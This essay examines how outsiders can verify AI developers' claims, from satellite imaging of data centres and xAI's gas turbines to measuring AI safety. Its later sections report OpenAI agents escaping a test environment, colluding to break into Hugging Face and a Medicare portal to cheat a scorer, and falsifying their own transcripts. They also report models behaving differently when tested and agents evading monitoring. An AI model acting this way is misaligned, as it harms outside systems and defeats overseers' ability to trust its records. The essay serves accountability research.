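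Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced a database of 13 US data centres, which held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide, or around 15 percent. The database now covers 96 sites in several countries, with 15.1 GW of IT power. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that these sites held 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The unlisted capacity isn't necessarily hidden, because the database mostly omits data centres that opened before 2024 and the researchers look for the largest sites first.

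A site's power is an imperfect guide to its computing capacity. The largest site by IT power is Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW, but Colossus 2 in Memphis has about a third more computing capacity with 946 MW. Amazon uses its own chips at many of its sites, so an outsider who assumed Nvidia chips everywhere would badly misjudge New Carlisle's capacity.

Forecasts are less certain than counts of installed equipment. At the launch in November 2025, Epoch AI expected five sites to pass 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2026. Facility power is 20 to 50 percent above IT power, so its current figures imply that New Carlisle and Colossus 2 have passed 1 GW and that Abilene is close to it or slightly over. Microsoft's site in Fayetteville, Georgia, now listed as Fairwater Atlanta, has 636 MW of IT power, which means at most about 950 MW of facility power. Meta's Prometheus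 in Ohio is smaller still, since it is not among the five largest. Either construction at those two sites fell behind the forecast or Epoch AI has since revised its estimates.

### Comparing a builder's announcements with images

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* checked one builder's claim against satellite imagery. Khazna, a data-centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100 MW site in Ajman. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed soil, so the announcement was accurate.

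On 21 April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows that the foundations were unfinished, and others from May and June show crews still covering them with what look like concrete slabs. The steel seems to have neared completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", as the study acknowledges, but Khazna's schedule also slipped. In October 2024 it said the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, and six months later it gave a date of December 2026 for the initial phase.

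Satellite imagery is well suited to tracking construction, which changes a large area slowly. Old images are cheap or free, though new high-resolution ones cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each. Much less is visible once a site is operating. Ordinary satellite images don't show chips, and parked cars show only that staff are probably there. The study's author, a professional imagery analyst, also considers images a poor way to find data centres without a lead, since many data centres look like other industrial buildings.

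Combining imagery with documents can fill some gaps. The Memphis utility had said that one substation at xAI's Colossus data centre would supply 150 MW. A later image showed another substation of about the same size. The study inferred that it had a similar capacity, and the utility's plans confirmed this. The study's author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so the study is not an independent check of Epoch AI's methods.

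### Counting xAI's gas turbines

Colossus also prompted a dispute over an environmental claim. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, started the data centre in June 2024 and ran it largely on portable gas turbines while it waited for grid power. Such turbines emit formaldehyde and smog-forming nitrogen oxides. On-site gas power appeals to AI companies because it could cut the time needed to get a data centre running from seven years to two, according to Transformer's *Why the AI industry can’t resist dirty on-site gas turbines*.

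On 31 March 2025, a volunteer pilots' group photographed xAI's datacenter site from a plane for the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which represents residents' groups. SELC's *New images reveal Elon Musk's xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* reported 35 turbines with a combined capacity of 422 MW, none with an air permit. xAI's application for permits for 15 turbines was still pending in April 2025, although according to the Federation's study the company had been offered permits for 15 in 2024.

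Days after the photographs came out, the mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, said he had been in contact with xAI. "There are 35, but there are only 15 that are on," he told a public forum. Kerr (2025), in *USA*, reported that SELC then obtained thermal images in which 33 turbines were giving off significant heat. A stored turbine should be about as warm as its surroundings, so most or all of the 33 were probably running. Neither xAI, the mayor nor the county health department responded to Kerr's questions.

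The images are strong evidence against the mayor's number, even though the group that commissioned them was campaigning against the turbines. A few of the 18 extra turbines may have been cooling down after a recent shutdown, but probably not all of them. The images don't show how much power each turbine was producing or what was in its exhaust, and they cover only one moment.

xAI's side defended the turbines on legal grounds. In a webinar quoted by Willison (2025), a speaker named Lynn said that temporary sources could stay for up to 364 days without a permit. In May the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) announced that the site now had 150 MW of grid power and that crews would remove temporary turbines over the next two months. About half of those operating would keep running until a second substation came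 into service, which was planned for the autumn, and would then serve as backup. Half of 33 is close to the 15 for which xAI wanted a permit, while half of the mayor's 15 would have been seven or eight. The chamber said public criticism had not prompted the removal, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Removes Gas Turbines From Memphis Data Center After Public Outcry*. Images can confirm that turbines have gone, but not why.

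In July 2025 the county gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines. SELC said in Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* that thermal images from 1 July showed 24 still on site. By 19 October the Federation of American Scientists could count only 12 in a satellite image, which is within the permit's limit.

### The same dispute in Mississippi

xAI, now part of SpaceX and also known as SpaceXAI, put the turbines for its next data centre, Colossus 2, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. State regulators treated them as exempt from permits because they sat on trailers. In January 2026 EPA issued a rule reiterating that such turbines need permits, and nearly two weeks later a drone with a thermal camera recorded more than a dozen running without one, according to Floodlight's *Thermal Drone Footage Shows Musk’s AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*. xAI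 did not respond to Floodlight.

Documents revealed more than the drone did. Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* used emails from a public records request to count 59 unpermitted turbines in July 2026, about twice the 27 that xAI had acknowledged. But xAI's number was from January, and in April the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, also counted at least 27 in a lawsuit. xAI may have added the rest after that. Monthly satellite images would show whether it did, since the turbines stand outdoors.

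On 30 July the company announced an agreement with the state to remove all 69 temporary turbines then at Southaven (Broadband Breakfast, *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center*, 2026). The removal will take a year (Campbell, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*, 2026). In October a federal judge refused to dismiss the NAACP's case and found that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's rules (The Vanguard USA, *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, 2026). The state regulator replied that the order doesn't bind it. In November the state's permit board upheld a permit for 41 permanent turbines (Ireland, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*, 2026).

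As with methane plumes, remote sensing settled a question of fact, but the parties kept arguing about the law. It could also have helped sooner at Southaven. According to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*, state inspectors confirmed in July 2026 that the company had begun construction on about 30 acres there without water permits, and work at one property seemed to have started around the beginning of the year. Thirty acres is about 1,200 Sentinel-2 pixels, so anyone comparing the free images would probably have noticed the clearing months earlier.

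### What computing capacity can't show

In all these cases, outsiders measured construction, power or pollution. None of the images shows which model a company is training, how the model behaves or what safeguards it has. It can even be unclear which developer is using a site. xAI built Colossus 1 for its own chatbot, Grok, but in May 2026 it agreed to give a competitor, Anthropic, access to 300 MW of computing capacity there. The roof and cooling towers need not change when one developer's work replaces another's. Cloud companies often keep such arrangements secret, so Epoch AI may know a site's capacity without knowing who uses it.

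Imagery works well for testing claims about the pace of construction, as at Ajman. Claims about energy use are harder to test, because capacity sets only an upper limit. AI data centres typically use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, according to Epoch AI, so a 147 MW building would use roughly 0.8 to 1 terawatt-hours a year. If its owner reported 0.3 terawatt-hours, the building would have to be averaging 23 percent of capacity. It would be strange to use such expensive chips so little, but a few daytime images couldn't rule it out. Repeated thermal images might, and satellites are starting to supply them. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, has thermal pixels as small as 3.5 metres, fine enough to pick out large equipment.

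Governments could also use imagery to check a limit on computing, if they ever agreed on one. The Federation's study recommends it as one layer of verification and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already has a satellite imagery team for nuclear safeguards. How well it worked would depend on what was limited. If a treaty capped each site at 100,000 H100-equivalents, an estimate of 126,000 with an error factor of 1.4 wouldn't establish a breach, because the true figure could be anywhere from 90,000 to 176,000. An estimate of 200,000 would be much stronger evidence, since even the low end would be 143,000. Uncertainty about the type of chip would widen both ranges.

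A limit on the size of a training run would be much harder to check. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, the Abilene building could reach it in under five days at full speed. An image would show that the building could break the limit, but not whether it had spent those days training a model or answering users' questions.

A developer could also weaken either check by dispersing its chips. Thirty 5 MW sites would hold about as many chips as the single Abilene building, and each could fit inside an existing commercial building with unremarkable cooling. Epoch AI already warns that it is more likely to miss data centres below 100 MW, and that there are many of these, which could add up to a significant amount of computing. Dispersal would make training less efficient, because the chips have to keep exchanging results and the links between sites are slower than those inside a building. Slower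 links matter less for answering users, since a small group of chips can handle each request.

Chip sales would then be the better evidence. Only a few companies design the most advanced chips, so their total sales can be compared with the capacity outsiders have located. On that comparison, Epoch AI estimates that about half the world's AI computing capacity is currently unlocated, with an uncertainty range of 21 to 70 percent. A gap that large could conceal a breach by a dispersed developer, and closing it would require records of who bought the chips and where they installed them.

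## Is there a measurable outcome for AI safety?

Outsiders can check some of AI developers' safety claims, but AI safety has no single measure comparable to the tonnes of methane a gas field emits. Anyone with an account can test how a released model answers requests. Outsiders usually can't learn what an unreleased model does unless it harms someone who notices or the developer reports it, and nobody can directly measure the chance of a catastrophe.

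### Four kinds of claim

A developer may claim that a released model refuses certain requests, such as requests for instructions on making a weapon. OpenAI has published its own scores on tests of such refusals since 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. A developer may also claim that a model it uses only internally can't escape its test environment, that the risk of catastrophe is low, or that staff followed the company's published safety policy. The table compares these claims with the five conditions for an outside check of an environmental claim.

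| Claim | Agreed unit for an outcome | Outsiders can sense it without permission | Known error | Traceable to a company | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A released model refuses certain requests | Share of test requests refused | Mostly | For the requests tested | Yes | If testers publish |
| An internal model stays contained | Number of escapes, though definitions differ | Only if a victim notices | No | Often only with the developer's help | Little, since the developer holds most records |
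| Catastrophic risk is low | None for the probability | No | No | Not applicable | Written arguments only |
| The company followed its policy | None, because this is a process | Only for promises kept in public | No | Yes | Partly |

The claim about catastrophe is the hardest to measure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Deaths and dollars can be counted, but the claim concerns the probability of something that hasn't happened. Developers therefore argue the case in writing, and reviewers can judge only the argument. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report drew on a survey about use of the model, which METR considered weak evidence,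 partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR's criticism doesn't show that the risk is high, because the report's conclusion could still be true.

Outsiders can check a few promises about policy. In May 2025, for instance, anyone could see that xAI had missed its deadline for publishing a safety report. But outsiders need internal records to find out whether staff ran the promised tests and whether a bad result would have stopped a release.

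### Testing a released model

Black-box access is the ability to send inputs to a model and read its outputs without seeing its internals. A tester might write 1,000 requests that the model should refuse and count how many it answers. If it answers 30, the failure rate is 3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 4 percent.

That figure describes single requests, but someone who badly wants an answer will try again. If each new wording has an independent 3 percent chance of success, someone who makes 50 attempts has a 78 percent chance of getting at least one answer. A developer could truthfully report that its model refuses 97 percent of harmful requests even though most users who keep trying eventually get an answer.

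Government testers have produced one of the few independent figures. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that in 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its user, and succeeded about half the time. The testers worked in partnership with OpenAI, so the company could have refused the test. The figure also covers only one kind of attack on the 2025 version of the product.

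Companies can restrict black-box testing through their terms of use and can change a model without telling users. Anthropic's terms ban customers from using its model, Claude, to train competing models. When it released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it planned to invisibly degrade the model's performance for people using it to develop frontier AI. Anthropic dropped the plan, according to *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The plan was aimed at competitors, but a safety tester might send similar requests. If the system had mistaken a tester for a competitor, the tester would have unknowingly measured a worse model than other customers were using.

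Ordinary updates cause a milder version of the same problem, because a result from March may no longer hold in June. Testers can repeat the same requests on a schedule and date each result, much as a satellite revisits a gas field. They would need to keep some requests secret, since a developer could train a model to refuse the requests on a published list.

Test results also depend on which safeguards are switched on. Anthropic openly reroutes some Fable 5 questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model, so a black-box test measures the whole service. That is appropriate for checking a claim about what customers can get, but it gives little evidence of what Fable 5 could do without the rerouting. In other tests, evaluators deliberately lower a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. OpenAI (2026) points out that the results of such tests don't show how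 its publicly available products ordinarily behave.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. Suppose a model answers 5 percent of harmful requests in ordinary use, but recognises 80 percent of test requests and refuses all of those. The measured failure rate will be 1 percent, and adding more test requests of the same kind would only narrow the margin of error around that incorrect figure.

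Outsiders can't run black-box tests on models that a company keeps internal. In the summer of 2026, outsiders learned about two such OpenAI models from break-ins.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks by running commands themselves. OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet, but it acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that they got round its controls. On 11 July agents began running commands on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

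*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate with one another, and that some 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were trying to cheat on their test by using Hugging Face's data to find out how the automatic scoring worked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they reached 41 production servers.

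Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using monitoring software that picks out suspicious patterns with AI. Its staff reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, correctly described an attack by autonomous agents, but Hugging Face did not know whose model had powered them.

OpenAI didn't know either. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security tool flagged agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, but staff did not at first connect it with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face's own investigation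 had also found an OpenAI hostname.

An outsider had therefore measured part of the outcome, without OpenAI's permission, at least four days before OpenAI identified itself as the source. This is the best evidence so far that outside detection can work, although this attack was easier to detect because it was very large and the victim was a technology company with good monitoring. Hugging Face still relied on OpenAI to identify the source. It might eventually have traced the hostname to the right company, but on 16 July it still thought the model could be either commercial or freely downloadable.

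OpenAI's discovery was also partly luck. The 19 July alert came from activity that was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone, the company might have taken longer to realise what they had done.

### The break-in at Medicare

The second victim did not notice the breach. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

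OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after searching back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Agency staff saw the email the next day, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
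|---|---|---|
| First commands on the victim's server | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI knew its agents were involved | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI contacted the victim about it | 20 July | 10 September |
| Time from first commands to that contact | 9 days | 83 days |
| How the victim found out | Its own monitoring | OpenAI's email |

The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". The case matters more as a test of whether such breaches are detected. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's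 email. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but should have told those affected much sooner.

The delay was partly the government's fault, since its systems had missed the intrusion. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). But better monitoring of Australian government systems wouldn't help the next victim elsewhere. One methane satellite can observe many companies' sites, whereas detecting intrusions by AI agents requires working monitoring on every system an agent might enter.

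### What a count of incidents measures

Incidents are real outcomes, so counting them might be a way to compare developers. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents. The two figures needn't match, since one incident can affect several organisations.

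The number of incidents a developer reports depends on how hard it looks as well as on how many occur. OpenAI has said it is spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for past misbehaviour. Anthropic told the Australian parliamentary inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving its own models and Australian government websites. Its models may have behaved better there, or it may have searched less thoroughly. If one developer finds and reports 80 of its 100 incidents, and another finds and reports 20 of its 200, the second will appear four times safer despite having twice as many incidents. Methane reporting has the same problem, because a company that starts measuring properly often has to report more gas.

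A count of incidents also needs a denominator, the number of agent runs, which only the developer knows. If OpenAI's 80 alleged incidents came from a billion runs, the rate would be 0.08 per million. That sounds tiny, but the incidents include a break-in at a major technology company, so an outsider would also want to weigh them by severity. There is no agreement on how many minor trespasses equal one attack like the one on Hugging Face.

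Reports from victims could still help estimate how many incidents a developer misses. Suppose the developer's log lists 80 incidents, victims independently discover 20, and 16 of those 20 are also in the log. The developer caught 80 percent of the incidents that victims found, so the true total is probably near 100. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The estimate will be too low if developers and victims tend to notice the same conspicuous incidents, which seems likely. The method also requires victims to know whose agent caused the incident.

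Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome this. A legal duty to report might have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, but it can't make a company report an incident it hasn't found.

The records themselves may be unreliable. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to alter the transcripts of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated had been successfully falsified in places, always on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer rather than human investigators. Still, an AI system with enough access might edit the log that people use to judge it, a risk that doesn't arise when satellites measure methane.

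### Scorecards and benchmarks

Scorecards avoid the problem of missing incidents by grading what companies do to prevent them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, publishes one of the best known. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Anthropic led because of its transparency, safety framework, research and governance, which are mostly process measures.

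The index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because the company ran a broader set of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. It came out in July 2026, the same month OpenAI's agents broke out of one of the company's tests and attacked Hugging Face. The ranking may still have been fair, since OpenAI may well have tested more than its competitors. But it didn't show that OpenAI's tests were well contained, just as a count of methane action plans can't show how much gas escapes.

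Safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, look more like outcome measures because they score a model's behaviour. But a higher score may come from greater general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with general capability and with the amount of computing used in training. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in its model as progress on safety.

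For example, a benchmark might ask medical questions and count dangerous errors. A larger model would make fewer errors because it knows more medicine, even if nobody had done any safety work on it. The score would still be useful, since patients benefit from fewer errors, but it couldn't show whether the company's safety programme achieved anything or whether the model would refuse to help a poisoner. The paper recommended measures that researchers can separate from general capability by experiment.

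Later work has raised the further problem that training can teach a model to please its grader. Apollo Research reports from its work with OpenAI that, as reinforcement learning (training by reward) progressed, models could increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions. A rising benchmark score might then reflect skill at satisfying graders. Researchers have started to examine the tests as well as the models. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the research group Transluce, describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and attempts to cheat.

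### Why rare harms resist measurement

Even a perfect test can say little about events that almost never happen. Suppose a model faces 1,000 independent trials and never fails. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives the highest rate that the trials can't rule out with 95 percent confidence:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = about 0.003, or 0.3 percent

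If a model completes every trial without a failure, three divided by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit on its failure rate, with 95 percent confidence. After 1,000 such trials, the rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, which would mean 3,000 failures a day if users sent the model a million requests of the kind tested daily. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

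The trials must also be independent. If the 1,000 requests consist of 20 questions with 50 wordings each, and the model treats all wordings of a question alike, they amount to only 20 trials. The upper limit then rises from 0.3 percent to 14 percent. The trials must resemble real use too, which is harder to guarantee. A thousand polite questions from a researcher are weak evidence of how the model will behave in a long session with a determined criminal, or as an agent that has worked unsupervised for three days on a task it can't complete.

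Nobody can run trials of catastrophes, so the nearest substitute is experience. Suppose five developers had each operated for four years without causing a disaster. With those 20 developer-years, the same calculation would still allow a yearly risk of up to 14 percent for each developer. Even this overstates the evidence, because the models of the fourth year are far more capable than those of the first, so the early years are a poor guide to the current risk.

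Methane researchers could test their instruments by releasing gas on purpose. AI testers can't stage a catastrophe, but they can stage smaller misbehaviour and see whether a developer's monitoring catches it. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, did something similar at OpenAI in July and August 2026, when they looked for ways to get past the company's internal monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. If testers staged a known number of violations without warning, the share caught would be a real measurement of the monitor's performance, with a known error, but it wouldn't show how often agents misbehave.

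### Does safety have an outcome at all?

One position is that AI safety has no outcome comparable to emissions. Analysts can add up methane emissions and compare companies because a tonne from any well warms the climate by the same amount, but AI harms have no common unit. Safety is also largely about events that haven't happened, and a developer running a high risk can look exactly like a safe one for years. Finally, an AI system can change the result by behaving differently when it recognises a test, or by altering a log. On this view, a number for AI safety would mislead people more than it informed them, because companies would improve the number without reducing the danger.

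The other position is that a single measure is too much to ask, since environmental harm doesn't have one either. Analysts measure methane in tonnes and forest in hectares without trying to combine them. Similarly, researchers could separately measure how often a released model gives forbidden answers, how many unauthorised intrusions occur per million agent runs, and what share of staged violations a monitor catches. Each figure would test a specific claim. The first figures may be crude, but so were early methane measurements, which improved after people began to rely on them.

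The second position is stronger for claims about refusals and containment, where people can define and count the failures. The first is right about catastrophe. A developer with few intrusions probably has better controls than one with many, but no one knows how to convert a rate of small incidents into a probability of a large one. Outsiders can measure refusals themselves, but the other two figures require data from inside the company.

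### Access by permission

Developers have begun to admit some outside evaluators. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic promised to host evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

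| Evaluators | What they can see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six researchers have company laptops and tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk staff | Anthropic can remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people have four months with selected models, training data and monitoring records | They need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence to publish what staff tell them |
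| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests, for six weeks | They can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

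UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's publications, and that METR can say publicly whether it thinks a deletion was justified. OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argued that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms largely support the criticism.

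OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Companies have a fair reason for caution, because an evaluator who moves to a competitor could take trade secrets with them. That risk justifies removing some details from a report, but not choosing which employees an evaluator may interview.

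The blogger thezvi welcomed the pilots in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but noted that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR's work at Anthropic does cover that company's practices.

Embedded evaluators can see far more than a satellite could. In six days at OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues read agents' reasoning and established why the agents had attacked Hugging Face, which no outside sensor could have done. But OpenAI had asked for the investigation and set its scope, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response.

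Payment can also weaken an evaluator's independence. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to act as an embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. Auditors of methane figures also have paying clients, but outsiders can compare those figures with satellite measurements. Outsiders have no such independent measurement for most of what Accenture will examine.

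Developers can also withdraw permission for outside testing. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic had worked with the UK's AI Security Institute before but declined to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 ahead of release.

A treaty or law could make some access compulsory. Researchers have drafted systems to verify what the chips in a data centre are doing. Devices would copy the traffic on the data centre's internal network and send an inspector only a digital fingerprint of each piece, which reveals nothing about the content. The inspector would pick pieces at random, and the owner would have to produce the originals in a secure room on site, where a computer would check them against the fingerprints and the agreed rules. If 1 percent of the work broke the rules and the checks recognised every violation, 300 random checks would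 have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation.

Such a system would come closer to measuring what developers do than counting cooling fans in satellite images does. But governments would first have to agree on the rules and get the devices installed, and the devices would provide no information about a data centre that the inspectors didn't know existed.

### Measurement that a company can't refuse

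Without new laws, outsiders have two sources of evidence that don't require a developer's agreement. First, they can test released models through ordinary accounts, and a company would find it hard to block every tester without also blocking customers. The second source is the logs of organisations whose systems AI agents enter without permission.

Researchers could add to those logs by running decoy servers, which security teams already use to attract and record hackers. An agent that broke into one would leave evidence of its methods, even if its developer hadn't noticed that it had left its test environment. Decoys would catch only the agents that found them, so an empty log, like a blank satellite image, would be weak evidence of good behaviour. The decoy's owner might also not know whose agent had broken in. Hugging Face found an OpenAI hostname among its evidence, but a more careful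 agent might not leave one.
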